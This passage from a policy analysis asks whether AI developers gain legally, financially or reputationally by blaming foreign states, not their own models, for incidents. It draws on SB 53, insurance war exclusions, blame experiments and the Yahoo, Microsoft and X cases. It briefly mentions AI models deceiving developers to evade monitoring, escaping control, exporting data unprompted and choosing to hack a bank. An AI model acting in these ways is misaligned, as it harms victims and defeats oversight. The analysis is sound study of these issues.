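California's SB 53 requires developers of the most heavily trained models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the law's text, which defines four categories of incident: unauthorised access to a model's weights that results in death or injury, harm from a "catastrophic risk", loss of control of a model that causes death or injury, and a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls.

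A catastrophic risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. Whether human direction matters depends on the kind of harm. Expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon counts no matter who asked for it. A cyberattack counts only if the model carried it out "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". A model's escape from the control of its developer or user also counts.

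Naming a foreign state can therefore remove some incidents from the list of things that the developer must report:

| Incident | A state directs the model | The model acts alone |
|---|---|---|
| Help with a chemical weapon that kills 60 people | Reportable | Reportable |
| Cyberattack that does $2 billion of damage | Not reportable as a cyberattack if people meaningfully supervised it | Reportable |
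| Break-in that delays medicines and injures one patient | Reportable if the state got at the weights and this led to the injury; ordinary misuse is not | Reportable if the developer lost control of the model |
| Model deceives its developer to avoid monitoring, and nobody is hurt | No category for misuse | Reportable if it shows materially increased catastrophic risk |

The cyberattack row is open to interpretation. An officer who starts an agent on Friday and looks at the results on Monday has arguably not supervised it meaningfully. But if the officer approved each new target, the attack probably falls outside the definition. The developer would describe the officer's role, so it could also slant that description without making up a state's involvement.

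The definition will soon reach beyond California. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), LawAI's analysis of the Hugging Face breach, notes that New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 define critical safety incidents identically. Arnold and Llerena doubt that the breach was reportable, because three of the categories require actual harm well beyond what Hugging Face suffered, so only the deception category could apply. To fit that category, the models must have deceived OpenAI outside a test designed to provoke deception, and in a way that showed materially increased catastrophic risk. They think the last condition would be the hardest to meet.

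If so, in most incidents the developer gains nothing from this loophole, because it wouldn't have to report an autonomous break-in anyway. A required report contains only the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a short description and whether the incident involved internal use of the model. California exempts these reports from its public records law. The maximum penalty for failing to file one is $1 million, much less than the $28 million the developer in the apportionment example expected to save.

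SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with the same maximum penalty. It exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. This exemption would not protect a company that lied about a state's role, but it might protect one that stopped its inquiry early, if the company could persuade a court that stopping was reasonable. A company with public shareholders may worry more about the penalties for misleading investors.

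### Espionage as a defence in the personnel-records case

In at least one large case, defendants used suspected state involvement to argue that victims had little basis for complaint. In 2014, hackers broke into databases of the US Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the federal government's human resources agency. They took nearly 21.5 million records from background investigations and more than four million personnel files, along with about 5.6 million sets of fingerprints. Employees sued OPM and KeyPoint, a contractor whose stolen login details the hackers had used.

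To bring a case in federal court, a plaintiff needs an actual injury or a substantial risk of one. The employees said they faced identity theft. OPM replied that this was "not just a data breach" but a particular sort of cyberattack on the United States, and that nothing suggested the sophisticated attackers wanted to commit fraud. If spies took the records to identify agents or recruit informants, they presumably had no plans to steal from employees.

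The argument worked in 2017, when the district court dismissed the claims. The court appears to have relied partly on news articles and congressional reports about suspected Chinese government involvement, although the employees' complaints had not identified the hackers. Two years later the appeal court reversed that part of the decision. In its opinion, available on FindLaw as *In re U.S. Office of Personnel Management Data Security Breach Litigation*, it criticised the lower court for acting on its own surmise about China. The judges also said that espionage and identity theft aren't mutually exclusive, and some of the employees had already found fraudulent accounts and tax returns in their names.

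One of the three judges disagreed. *In re U.S. Office of Personnel Management Data Security Breach Litigation*, a *Harvard Law Review* comment on the decision, reports that Judge Williams considered espionage the "obvious" explanation for a theft of government employees' data from a government system. The comment also accuses the majority of speculating about what the hackers would do next. Counting the district judge, two of the four judges who heard the espionage argument gave it weight, and another court could easily find it persuasive.

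The majority's reasoning doesn't help defendants who want to argue that a state's actions were a superseding cause. OPM's inspector general had warned about serious security weaknesses since 2007, and in 2014 advised the agency to shut down systems that lacked a valid security authorisation, but OPM kept them running. The judges found that the employees had adequately alleged that the agency's failures led to their injuries, even though somebody else had carried out the theft. KeyPoint couldn't get the claims against it dismissed by blaming the hackers either. At this early stage of a case, courts assume that the plaintiffs' allegations are true, so the decision shows only that the claims could proceed.

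OPM and the contractor eventually settled for $63 million without admitting guilt, with between $700 and $10,000 for each person who could prove a loss (Nextgov 2022). The breaches affected about 22.1 million people, so the settlement was worth less than $3 per person affected. MeriTalk's *Judge Grants Final Approval for $63M of OPM Breach Payouts* describes the hackers as Chinese and state-sponsored, but the defendants still paid. It is hard to say how much the espionage argument saved OPM. It helped to win a dismissal that took two years to undo, and delay and uncertainty usually lower what plaintiffs will accept.

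An AI developer could make the same argument if the medicines distributor's database held patients' records. It could say that a foreign government wanted to know which soldiers were taking which drugs and had no interest in their credit cards. The argument would help a developer that would otherwise have to blame ordinary criminals. It would help much less if the alternative were to blame its own model, because a model that exported the database on its own would have no use for the credit cards either.

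### Insurance can make a state expensive

Insurance often gives developers a reason not to blame a foreign state, because many policies exclude acts of war and some now exclude attacks carried out for governments. The best-known dispute began in June 2017, when malicious software called NotPetya spread from a Ukrainian accounting program to companies around the world. At the drug maker Merck, it infected about 10,000 machines within 90 seconds and more than 40,000 in the end. Merck claimed over $1.4 billion, according to *After Important Cyber Insurance Victory for Policyholders* (2023), by the law firm K&L Gates.

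Merck's property policies covered damage to computer data but excluded loss from "hostile or warlike action" by a government or its agents. In March 2018, a month after the American and British governments publicly blamed Russia for the NotPetya attack, the insurers expressly raised the exclusion. Their consultant, Kroll, concluded with high confidence that people working for or on behalf of Russia had very likely orchestrated the attack. Merck disputed this. A victim normally has no reason to defend its suspected attacker, but Merck stood to lose its cover if the attribution held.

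The courts never decided who was responsible for NotPetya. In December 2021 a trial judge ruled that the war exclusion applied only to traditional forms of warfare, and that insurers had known about state cyberattacks but had not updated their wording. The Superior Court of New Jersey, Appellate Division, in *Merck & Co., Inc. v. Ace American Insurance Company* (2023), agreed that the exclusion did not cover NotPetya. By then many of the insurers had settled, but about $699 million of cover was still in dispute. Claims Journal's *N.J. Appeals Court Rules War Exclusion Doesn't Apply to NotPetya Attack* (2023) reports that eight of the 26 companies Merck had notified were still holding out. Those eight settled in January 2024, before the state's supreme court could rule.

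Insurers have since changed the wording. Lloyd's of London, a market where many insurers sell specialised cover, told its members in August 2022 to add a state-backed attack exclusion to standalone cyber policies starting on or after March 31, 2023. According to *State backed cyber attacks*, a summary by the law firm Browne Jacobson, the clause must exclude war and state-backed attacks that significantly impair a state's ability to function or its security capabilities. A policy would normally still cover an attack ordered by a foreign government that hurts only one company.

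DAC Beachcroft's *State-backed cyber-attack exclusions* (2024) recounts that some Lloyd's insurers thought the requirement made them uncompetitive because rivals elsewhere weren't bound by it. Lloyd's updated its requirements in May 2024 in *State backed cyber attack wordings*, a bulletin by its chief underwriting officer (Turk, 2024). The bulletin describes the original aim as managing the risk that one state-backed attack could cause losses across the whole market.

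An example shows how such a clause affects the choice of story. Give the AI developer $80 million of liability cover, with no excess to pay, and keep the distributor's $100 million loss and the 70% share of fault for the state. The developer itself then pays:

| Account | Several liability | Joint and several liability |
|---|---|---|
| The model acted alone | $20 million | $20 million |
| A state did it, and the insurer pays | Nothing | $20 million |
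| A state did it, and the exclusion applies | $30 million | $100 million |

Under joint and several liability, blaming a state can only hurt an insured developer. Under several liability, blaming a state costs the developer less on average if the chance that the exclusion applies is below two in three. For the break-in at the medicines distributor, that chance is probably tiny, because losing one distributor's database doesn't stop a country from functioning. It would be much higher if the attack had shut down hospitals or disabled an army's supply system.

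A developer's press statement can also affect the dispute with its insurer. Mallesons' *Lloyd's of London announces cyber-attack insurance exclusions*, another law firm's analysis, notes that when no government has attributed an attack, the insurer has to prove that a state was behind it. That would be much easier if the developer had publicly named a state with high confidence. The victim's insurer might also use the statement to refuse a claim, which would give the victim, here the distributor, more reason to sue the developer.

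How much this matters to AI companies depends on their insurance policies, which they don't publish. The Lloyd's requirement applies to standalone cyber insurance, but a developer sued by an outside victim may claim on a general or professional liability policy with different terms. The biggest developers may also face losses far larger than any cover they can buy.

Insurers are also starting to exclude AI. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard policy wordings for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. A clause that excludes any loss arising from generative AI would apply whether a spy directed the model or it acted alone, so admitting autonomous action would no longer bring an insurance advantage. In the example, a developer with such a clause would again pay $100 million if its model acted alone, and $30 million under several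 liability if a state directed it.

### The rules compared

The strengths below are judgements about a developer deciding whether to blame state misuse or its model's autonomous action for an incident like the one at the medicines distributor.

| Rule | Direction of the incentive | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Superseding cause in negligence | Towards blaming a state | Weak, because state hacking is foreseeable |
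| Several liability | Towards blaming a state | Strong, if the jury puts much of the fault on the state |
| Joint and several liability | Neither way | None |
| California's AB 316 | Towards blaming a state | Weak |
| New York's A8833 (not enacted) | Towards blaming a state that used an ordinary account | Strong if it became law |
| Rhode Island's H8052 (not enacted) | Towards blaming a state or a careless customer | Strong if it became law |
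| EU product liability directive | Neither way once the claimant shows a defect; towards a state before that | Weak, and limited to claims by individuals |
| SB 53's incident categories | Towards blaming a state, for cyberattacks | Weak |
| Espionage argument from the OPM case | Towards a state instead of ordinary criminals | Weak |
| State-backed attack exclusions | Away from blaming a state | Weak for an attack on one firm; strong for one that cripples a country |
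| Generative AI exclusions | Neither way directly, but they remove the insurance reason to avoid blaming a state | Moderate where a policy has one |

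## Experiments on whom people blame

Unlike courts and insurers, customers and voters have no written rules to follow when they decide how much to blame a developer. Their reactions make up much of A and B, the developer's losses if people believe that its model acted alone (A) or that a state misused it (B). Psychologists measure such reactions by having people read vignettes, which are short invented stories, and rate the characters. Nobody appears to have published a vignette experiment in which an AI developer blames a foreign state. But researchers have tested how people judge a developer when a user gave the criminal order, and how investors react when companies blame outside events for bad results.

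### An AI that robs a bank

Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, gave people in Britain and the United States a story in which a widely used AI system hacks hundreds of accounts at the fictional Zonda National Bank and causes losses of millions of dollars. Participants then rated each character from 0 to 100 on several questions, including how far it had caused the losses and how much blame it deserved. They rated the characters separately, so giving one more blame didn't require giving another less.

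In Study 2, about 160 people each read one of three versions. In the first, a user called Henry Brown tells the AI to make money by breaking into the bank's accounts. In the second, he only asks it to make money quickly, and the AI decides to hack the bank. In the third, he just tells the AI about his political ambitions. The AI works out that money would give it more influence over society, so it hacks the bank.

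| Version | Mean blame for Brown | Mean blame for the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Brown orders the hacking | 86.7 | 47.4 |
| Brown asks for money, and the AI decides to hack | 49.7 | 73.7 |
| The AI chooses both the goal and the means | 49.4 | 73.2 |

Participants blamed the AI about 26 points less when a human ordered the crime, which fits the suspicion that a developer benefits from saying its model was misused. The last two rows are almost identical, so once the AI had decided to hack, it hardly mattered to participants whether it was pursuing Brown's goal or its own.

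Study 3 swapped the roles, so that the AI gave the instructions and Brown did the hacking. Brown's blame score was 87 when he ordered the AI to hack the bank, but the AI's was only 57 when it gave Brown the same order. People seem readier to blame a human than an AI for the same act, and a story about a spy gives them a human to blame.

Neither study includes a person who gives a criminal order that the AI then exceeds, as happened with the foreign officer whose agent exported the medicines distributor's database unprompted. The officer and the agent both did something wrong, so participants might give both high blame ratings.

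### The developer's score

Study 4 added the company that made the AI. Of its participants, 81 read a version in which Brown orders the hacking, and 78 read one in which the AI decides to hack after he asks for money. In the table, p is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the two versions had the same effect.

| Rating | Brown orders the hacking | The AI decides to hack | p |
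|---|---|---|---|
| Blame: Brown | 87.5 | 36.4 | below 0.001 |
| Blame: the AI | 49.2 | 68.5 | below 0.001 |
| Blame: the developer | 77.8 | 82.2 | 0.290 |
| Causality: the developer | 77.9 | 81.8 | 0.337 |
| Foreseeability: the developer | 80.8 | 61.7 | below 0.001 |

The criminal order greatly changed how much blame Brown and the AI received, but the developer got nearly as much blame with it as without it. If a developer's losses were proportional to these blame scores, B would be about 95 when A is 100. With the penalty of 90 from the earlier example, lying would then benefit the developer only if the chance of exposure was below about 5%.

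That is some evidence, though not strong, against the idea that a misuse story protects the developer. The study was too small to rule out a moderate benefit. Calculated from the published averages and standard deviations, the 95% confidence interval for the difference in the developer's blame runs from about 4 points more under misuse to about 13 points less, and a 13-point reduction would be worthwhile for the developer.

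A bigger problem is that the developer did different things in the two versions. In the misuse version, where Brown orders the hacking, the developer had learned from its own tests that the AI could suggest ways to attack banks, and released it anyway to get ahead of competitors. In the other version, where the AI decides to hack, the developer had failed to test it properly. Many people would think it worse to ignore a known danger than to miss one. If participants thought so, the developer's worse behaviour in the misuse version could have cancelled out any reduction in blame due to Brown's guilt. The developer also has an excuse in the other version, because Brown goes shopping and leaves the AI unsupervised.

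Carro and Lagnado's experiment changed the developer's conduct and Brown's order at once, so it can't separate their effects on the developer's blame. They conclude that participants judged the developer similarly whether it had ignored its test results or not done the tests, but this assumes that the order made no difference. To conclude that the order made no difference, one would have to assume that the conduct didn't matter. The difference in foreseeability has the same problem, since participants who read that the developer had already found the danger would naturally say that it could have foreseen the harm.

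The developer was also at fault in both versions. No participant read about a company that had tested its model thoroughly and then fell for an intelligence service's false identity. Such a company might get a blame score much lower than 78.

Brown is an ordinary user who wants to make money quickly. A foreign intelligence service is more skilled, which might excuse the developer. But it is also more frightening, and people might expect a company with such a dangerous product to keep spies away from it. The vignettes also begin with the statement that "investigations confirmed" what happened. In a real incident, the public would hear much of the story from the developer and would have to decide whether to believe it.

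A developer may care how much people blame its model, as well as how much they blame the company. In Study 4, participants blamed the AI 19 points less when Brown ordered the hacking. A hospital that blames the model may cancel its contract even if it thinks no worse of the company, so claiming that someone misused the model could protect sales even if it didn't help the developer's reputation.

Study 5 suggests that a developer that sells only a language model might also shift a little blame by pointing to another firm's agent software. The study split the AI into a language model, which plans the hacking, and an agentic tool, which carries it out. When the AI chose to hack, the tool scored 79 for blame and the model 70. The story didn't say that different companies had made the two parts, though, and people might react differently if it had.

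### Does it matter who the hacker was?

In Security Boulevard's *Cybersecurity Breaches Degrade Consumer Trust, but Apathy Rises* (2025), Carlos Morales of the security firm Vercara says businesses do better when consumers blame a breach on a motivated attacker than when they learn that a mistake or a thieving employee caused it. This is one executive's opinion, but a well-known theory of public relations offers some support for it.

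W. Timothy Coombs's situational crisis communication theory groups crises by how responsible the public holds the organisation. In a victim crisis, such as an earthquake or a stranger poisoning a product, the public sees the organisation as one of those harmed and holds it responsible for very little. In a preventable crisis, managers knowingly took a risk or broke the rules, and the public holds them responsible for a lot. Accidents fall in between. A developer that blames spies is trying to move its incident from the preventable group to the victim group.

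A data breach doesn't fit neatly into either group, because the company was attacked but was also supposed to keep attackers out. *A framework for effective corporate communication after cyber security incidents* (2020), a review of how companies respond to breaches, cites an experiment by Chen and Jai in which people trusted a breached organisation less the more responsible they thought it was. Chen and Jai also argue that people are more likely to blame a company when they hear about the breach from the media. Diers-Lawson, in *Building Crisis Capacity With Data Breaches*, varied the type of organisation and whether it had known about the risk beforehand. AI developers have themselves warned about state hackers, so they would find it as hard to claim ignorance to the public as in court.

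*Experimental Measurement of Attitudes Regarding Cybercrime* (Graves, Acquisti and Anderson, 2014) is the closest test of whether the attacker's identity matters. Americans recruited online read about a programmer named Smith who finds a flaw in an insurance company's website and downloads 100,000 customer records. In one experiment, with 361 usable responses, Smith was either learning about security, looking for evidence of corporate corruption, or hoping to sell trade secrets. Participants rated the crime and the company on scales from 1 to 7.

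People considered Smith's crime much more wrongful when he wanted money than when he was a student (by 0.88 standard deviations) or an activist (by 0.79), on the underlying scale that the statistical model estimates. But his motive hardly changed how responsible they held the company. Its responsibility was 0.03 higher with the student than with the profit-seeker and 0.11 higher with the activist, and neither difference was statistically significant.

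The company's own conduct mattered more. In another experiment, with 276 responses, participants read that the insurer either had or hadn't installed the latest security updates on its servers. They held it more responsible if it hadn't, by 0.42. The motive experiment doesn't quite rule out an effect nearly that large, since the confidence interval for the activist reaches 0.40. Still, the two results suggest that people can condemn a hacker more without excusing the company he hacked.

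Graves, Acquisti and Anderson (2019), in *Perception Versus Punishment*, added a larger test in which 223 people each judged 25 versions of the crime. A profit motive raised their rating of how severely Smith deserved to be punished by about 10 points out of 100. More than tripling his sentence would offset an increase of about that size. Participants didn't rate the company's responsibility in this test, so it doesn't show whether a worse hacker makes the company seem less responsible.

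Smith cannot stand in for a state, however, because he works alone and his skill is the same whatever his motive. If people excuse a company that spies have hacked, it may be because they think nobody could have kept the spies out, and these experiments never varied how hard the attacker was to stop. Experiments that compare how people judge a breached company when the attacker is a state and when it is a criminal are hard to find, and none found so far reports a sample and an effect size for that comparison.

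A company that blames an outsider also risks being contradicted. *A framework for effective corporate communication after cyber security incidents* recounts that Ticketmaster tried to blame a supplier for a breach, and the supplier gave a conflicting and seemingly plausible account. A foreign state would also deny the accusation, but many people would expect it to deny everything. A developer that wants to avoid being credibly contradicted may therefore find it safer to blame a hostile government than a contractor.

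### Excuses and investors

Researchers have studied excuses for bad financial results much more thoroughly than excuses for hacking. *To blame or not to blame* (Barton and Mercer, 2005) reports an experiment with 124 financial analysts, and *Explaining poor financial performance to analysts* (Drake, 2004) describes the design of an earlier version with 94. Every analyst saw the same bad results from the same company. Some got no explanation, while others read that management blamed an earthquake in Turkey, with its epicentre either near the company's stores or far from them.

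Analysts who read about the nearby earthquake forecast higher earnings and valued the shares more highly than analysts who got no explanation. Those who read about the distant earthquake forecast lower earnings than analysts who got no explanation, and thought investors would demand a higher return for putting money into the company. Mercer's explanation was that people assume things must be very bad if management can't come up with a better excuse.

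An accusation against a state could likewise succeed or fail depending on how plausible it is. A foreign intelligence service has much more reason to break into an army's medicines supplier than a chain of garden centres. The accusation would also look far-fetched if the break-in began inside the developer's own test, where no customer had an account to misuse. But the analysts could only judge whether the excuse was plausible, so a plausible lie would presumably have worked as well as the truth.

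The earthquake was also a better excuse because it was over, so analysts could expect the following year's results to recover. Foreign hackers will probably try again, so an investor who believes the developer's story may expect the same thing to happen next year.

Outside the laboratory, companies that accept blame seem to do better later on. The Holmes Report's *Companies that accept responsibility outperform those that deflect blame* describes an archival study by Chance, Cicon and Ferris of 150 announcements of poor performance from 1993 to 2009. Slightly more than two-thirds blamed outside forces. The researchers tried to separate companies hurt by outside events from those at fault. *Poor Performance and the Value of Corporate Honesty (Digest Summary)* (Sanders, 2016) reports that companies that truthfully accepted blame later performed better than those that untruthfully blamed something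 else. Ferris warns that leaders of a firm that blames an external cause "can appear powerless or dishonest to shareholders".

Fiona Lee, Christopher Peterson and Larissa Tiedens reached a similar conclusion in 2004 using archival and experimental evidence. They compared explanations in annual reports from 1975 to 1995 with later share prices. Companies that took responsibility for poor results had higher share prices a year later, according to The Business Journal's *Companies Benefit by Accepting Blame for Poor Performance*. In their experiment, people who read a fictional company's report thought better of the company when it accepted blame. The experiment can show that the admission caused the better opinion, but the archival comparison can't show that admissions raised share prices, because well-run companies may be both more willing to admit mistakes and quicker to recover from them.

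Lee thinks accepting responsibility works because it "makes the organization appear more in control". An AI developer that says "We left the test network connected to the internet" admits a mistake it can fix quickly. If it says "Our model broke into a company, and we don't know why", it also accepts responsibility, but it shows investors that it is not in control. The benefits of candour in these studies may therefore apply much more to admitting a faulty test than to admitting that a model acted autonomously. When both played a part, a developer that wants to look honest and competent has a reason to stress the faulty test.

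Newer work on investors mostly favours accepting blame. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Why CEOs need to show more humility when results are poor* (2023) reports that analysts forecast higher earnings when chief executives cite more causes inside the company for a bad period. Wei Chen, in UNSW BusinessThink's *How to manage investor reactions to earnings estimates*, says that blaming outside factors for bad news can often backfire. These findings are consistent with the earthquake experiment if many real excuses resemble the distant earthquake.

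Readers' responses also depend on how much they know about computing. Monash Business School's *Watch that tone! How company disclosures on cyber incidents influence investor decisions* describes research on positively worded announcements of security breaches. Investors who knew little were more likely to invest after reading one, while those who knew a lot were more likely to be put off. A confident accusation without technical evidence might likewise reassure a developer's ordinary shareholders and annoy the security specialists who advise its biggest customers.

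### The missing experiment

An experiment on AI developers that blame states would have to vary the developer's account of the incident and keep its conduct the same across accounts. Participants could read about the break-in at the medicines distributor and then, depending on their group, one of four statements from the developer: that a foreign intelligence service had misused the model, that criminals had, that the model had acted on its own, or that the developer was still investigating. Comparing the first two groups would show whether blaming a state protects the developer more than blaming criminals does. Within each group, half the participants would read that the developer had tested the model carefully and half that it had cut corners.

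The experiment would need to be much larger than Study 4. If the answers varied as much as they did there, researchers would need about 440 people for each of the four accounts, or 1,760 in total, to have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point difference in blame between two accounts. They would need more people to test whether careful developers gain more than careless ones from naming a state. Blame scores alone would be limited evidence, so participants should also say whether they would renew a contract with the developer and how much compensation it should pay. Some participants should be people who buy software for hospitals and other businesses.

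In a second stage, an outside investigator would either confirm the developer's account or show that it was false. Of the participants told it was false, some would learn that the developer had lied, and others that it had honestly suspected a state and stopped looking too soon. Comparing their answers would give a first estimate of the penalty for lying. It would also test whether people punish an honest mistake less than a lie. The earlier calculation assumed that they do, which is why carelessness seemed to do the developer so little harm.

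The choice of accused state probably matters as well. American participants might readily believe an accusation against China but dismiss one against Canada. Running the same experiment in a country that is friendly with the accused state would show how much of the effect depends on whom people already distrust.

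## How companies named foreign states after earlier breaches

Companies blamed foreign states for break-ins long before AI agents could carry one out. In a few cases, prosecutors, regulators or outside investigators later published enough to check the company's first account. These cases bear on B, the loss if people believe that a state was involved, and on how long a misleading account can last. They are not direct evidence about A, the loss if people believe that a model acted alone, because all of the companies were victims of an attack and none had a product that could have done the damage by itself.

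### Yahoo's "state-sponsored actor"

In September 2016 the email and web company Yahoo told users that someone had stolen account information in late 2014. Yahoo wrote in its *Notice of Data Breach* that a recent investigation had confirmed the theft and that the company believed the thief was a "state-sponsored actor". The data may have included names, email addresses, telephone numbers, dates of birth and scrambled passwords. Yahoo didn't name the state or publish its evidence.

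Within days a security firm, InfoArmor, disputed this. It blamed professional criminals, whom it called Group E, and said they had sold the whole database at least three times, once to a state-sponsored buyer. Fox Business' *Yahoo Hackers Were Criminals Rather Than State-Sponsored, Security Firm Says* describes a test of the claim. The Wall Street Journal gave InfoArmor eight Yahoo accounts, and the firm supplied the passwords, birth dates, phone numbers and ZIP codes. InfoArmor evidently had real Yahoo data, but that didn't prove who had stolen it.

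InfoArmor also had a commercial interest, because it sold companies protection against identity theft, which is easier to sell when people fear criminals than spies. Reuters could not verify InfoArmor's report, according to Carrier Management (2016), and a US government source said there was no hard evidence yet that a state had sponsored the hack.

In March 2017 American prosecutors announced charges against two officers of the FSB, Russia's security service, and two criminal hackers. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Charges Russian FSB Officers And Their Criminal Conspirators For Hacking Yahoo*, the officers used a wanted hacker, Alexsey Belan, to get into Yahoo's network. In late 2014 he copied at least part of a database covering more than 500 million accounts. The group then forged cookies, the small files that keep a user logged in, to open at least 6,500 accounts,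 including some belonging to Russian journalists and to American and Russian officials. The officers also paid the other hacker, Karim Baratov, to break into more than 80 accounts at other email providers.

Prosecutors say Belan made money on the side by searching users' messages for credit card and gift card numbers, taking the contacts of more than 30 million accounts for a spam campaign, and redirecting some of Yahoo's search traffic to earn commissions. If the charges are true, a state was behind the theft, as Yahoo said, and a career criminal carried it out and profited from it, as InfoArmor said. But the charges don't confirm InfoArmor's story about Group E and its three sales.

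An investigator who identified Belan and looked no further would have called the breach ordinary crime, because he was already wanted for hacking American online shops. But an investigator would have missed the spam and the gift cards by looking only at the accounts belonging to journalists and officials. The FSB officers also gave Belan information about how their agency identifies criminal hackers, which would have helped him avoid detection.

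Yahoo's notice was misleading on a different point, when the company had learned of the theft. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC, 2018), which regulates what American listed companies tell investors, concluded that Yahoo's security team had learned within days of the December 2014 intrusion that Russian hackers had taken what the team called the company's "crown jewels". The 2016 notice referred to "a recent investigation", so users would naturally have thought that Yahoo had only just discovered the theft. Yahoo may have needed the later inquiry to establish the scale of the theft or the role of a state, but it had known for nearly two years that the data had been stolen.

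Yahoo agreed to pay the SEC $35 million for misleading investors by failing to disclose the breach. Yahoo had already settled a shareholder lawsuit for $80 million, according to the law firm Davis Polk's briefing *With $35 Million Fine, SEC Shows Late Cyberbreach Disclosure Can Result in Enforcement*. The two payments come to about 23 cents per stolen account. Verizon, which was buying Yahoo's main business, cut the purchase price by $350 million after Yahoo disclosed this breach and a larger one from 2013.

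None of these payments was a penalty for naming a state. The accusation may still have helped Yahoo for a while, because the argument with InfoArmor was about who had taken the data, not when Yahoo had learned of the theft, which was the more damaging question. There is no way to tell whether Yahoo intended this.

### Microsoft was right about China and wrong about the key

In July 2023 Microsoft disclosed that a China-based group, which it called Storm-0558, had been reading customers' email. The hackers had obtained a signing key, a secret code that Microsoft's systems use to recognise a logged-in user, and used it to forge logins. Fortune (2024) reports that they got into the mail of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the American ambassador to China. They had access to some mailboxes for at least six weeks and downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department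 alone.

The US Cyber Safety Review Board, a government panel that could investigate and recommend but not punish, published its report on the case in April 2024. It accepted that Chinese state hackers were responsible but concluded that the intrusion "was preventable and should never have occurred", according to the executive summary reproduced in Schneier on Security's *US Cyber Safety Review Board on the 2023 Microsoft Exchange Hack* (2024). The Board described a cascade of avoidable errors and called Microsoft's security culture inadequate. It also criticised Microsoft for not detecting the key's theft on its own, since a customer had to point out the suspicious activity.

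Microsoft's explanation of how the hackers got the key was wrong. In a post on September 6, 2023, it said that they had most likely found the key in a crash dump, a copy of a computer's memory that software saves when it fails. Windows Central (2024) quotes the Board's finding that Microsoft acknowledged in November that the post was inaccurate but did not correct it until March 12, 2024, after repeated questions from the Board. At that point Microsoft still didn't know how the hackers had obtained the key.

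Customers would probably have cared more about that error than about a mistake over the hackers' nationality, because if nobody knew how the key had leaked, the same route might still be open. If it had leaked through a crash dump, Microsoft could fix how it handled crash dumps and say the danger was over. A company therefore has reason to settle on a cause quickly, even when it has identified the attacker correctly.

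The Board's findings also suggest that a state's skill doesn't excuse the company it attacks. The Board knew that a state was responsible and still thought Microsoft should have prevented the intrusion, partly because other cloud companies used safeguards that Microsoft lacked. But the Board examined few incidents, and most companies that name a state can expect no similar review. Until April 2024, the public knew from Microsoft who the hackers were but had no comparable account of Microsoft's own mistakes.

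### Internet addresses "in the Ukraine area"

The social network X suffered several hours of outages on March 10, 2025. Its owner, Elon Musk, posted that the attackers had used a lot of resources and added: "Either a large, coordinated group and/or a country is involved." According to The Next Web (2025), he said in a television interview that day that X wasn't sure exactly what had happened, but that the attack had come from internet addresses "originating in the Ukraine area". The Washington Times (2025) notes that he did not formally accuse Ukraine's government or Ukrainian hackers and offered no proof that they were involved. The IT Army of Ukraine, a group of activist hackers, had denied taking part before he mentioned the country.

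Specialists gave several reasons to distrust this evidence. The outage looked like a distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack, in which thousands of machines flood a website with traffic until it stops responding. Those machines usually belong to people who don't know a hacker controls them, so an address in Ukraine may mean only that somebody there owns an infected router. Attackers can also fake the source addresses of their traffic.

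Toby Lewis, an analyst at the security firm Darktrace, called the incident a "fairly standard DDoS attack", which doesn't fit well with Musk's suggestion that it needed the resources of a country. The day after the outage, a US official told reporters that the government had no specific intelligence about who was responsible, according to Fortune (2025). Musk was a top adviser to the president at the time, so the official had no obvious reason to undercut him.

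Five months later, prosecutors charged Ethan Foltz, a 22-year-old from Oregon, with helping to run Rapper Bot, a network of 65,000 to 95,000 hijacked devices, mostly video recorders and home routers, that customers could rent for DDoS attacks. KrebsOnSecurity (2025) says Rapper Bot was reportedly responsible for the outage at X. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Oregon man charged with administering “Rapper Bot” DDoS-for-hire Botnet* lists "a popular social media platform" among the victims but doesn't name it. Complex's *Oregon Man, 22, Accused of Massive 'Rapper Bot' Cyber Attacks* cites a local news report that Foltz told investigators he had suspended the customers who attacked X.

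If that is right, somebody rented the network and chose the target. The public still doesn't know who, and it could have been a government. Foltz admitted to wiping the logs about once a week, and the attack figures in the complaint begin in April 2025, the month after the outage. Nothing published so far points to a government, and most of the regular customers that prosecutors describe were extorting online businesses. But neither the charge against Foltz nor the addresses prove whether a state was involved.

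Engadget's *Prosecutors charge man who allegedly used botnet to take down X* reports that security researchers had also suggested X might have left some of its servers unsecured. Talk of a country with large resources would make such a lapse seem less important. Musk's remark seems to have done X no harm. The company had no public shareholders who could sue over it, as Yahoo's shareholders did.

A developer should be just as careful with addresses in the case of the medicines distributor, where the stolen database went to a rented server abroad. An indicator of compromise is a technical trace, such as an internet address or a file signature, that others can search for on their own networks. Musk named a region but gave no addresses, so nobody outside X could check his statement. Even with a full list, other companies could mainly have spotted the attack, and would have learned little about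 who had ordered it.

### Four companies that played down a state attack

Some companies have left a state out of their account of a breach when they should have mentioned it. In 2020 security researchers discovered that hackers had hidden malicious code in updates to Orion, SolarWinds' network management program, and used it to enter customers' systems. The US government later blamed Russia's foreign intelligence service. In October 2024 the SEC announced settlements with four technology companies that had known the hackers probably responsible for the SolarWinds attack had also been in their systems. The table is based on the SEC's announcement, which the pseudonymous blogger Dissent (2024) reposted in *SEC Charges Four Companies With Misleading Cyber Disclosures*.

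| Company | Penalty | The SEC's main complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Unisys | $4 million | It described the risk of an intrusion as hypothetical after two intrusions in which hackers took gigabytes of data |
| Avaya | $1 million | It mentioned a limited number of emails but not at least 145 files that the hackers had also reached |
| Check Point | $995,000 | It described intrusions and their risks only in generic terms |
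| Mimecast | $990,000 | It did not say what kind of code the hackers took or how many encrypted passwords and similar credentials they reached |

According to the law firm Cleary Gottlieb, the SEC said in its order against Check Point that the intrusion mattered to investors because the attacker was probably a nation state and because it had stayed in the network unmonitored for several months. Another law firm, McDermott Will & Emery, adds that the SEC seemed to think the attacker's identity was important because Check Point sells security products. In its order against Avaya, the SEC also listed the likely role of a nation state among the facts the company had left out. The SEC's main complaints against Unisys and Mimecast did not concern who the hackers were.

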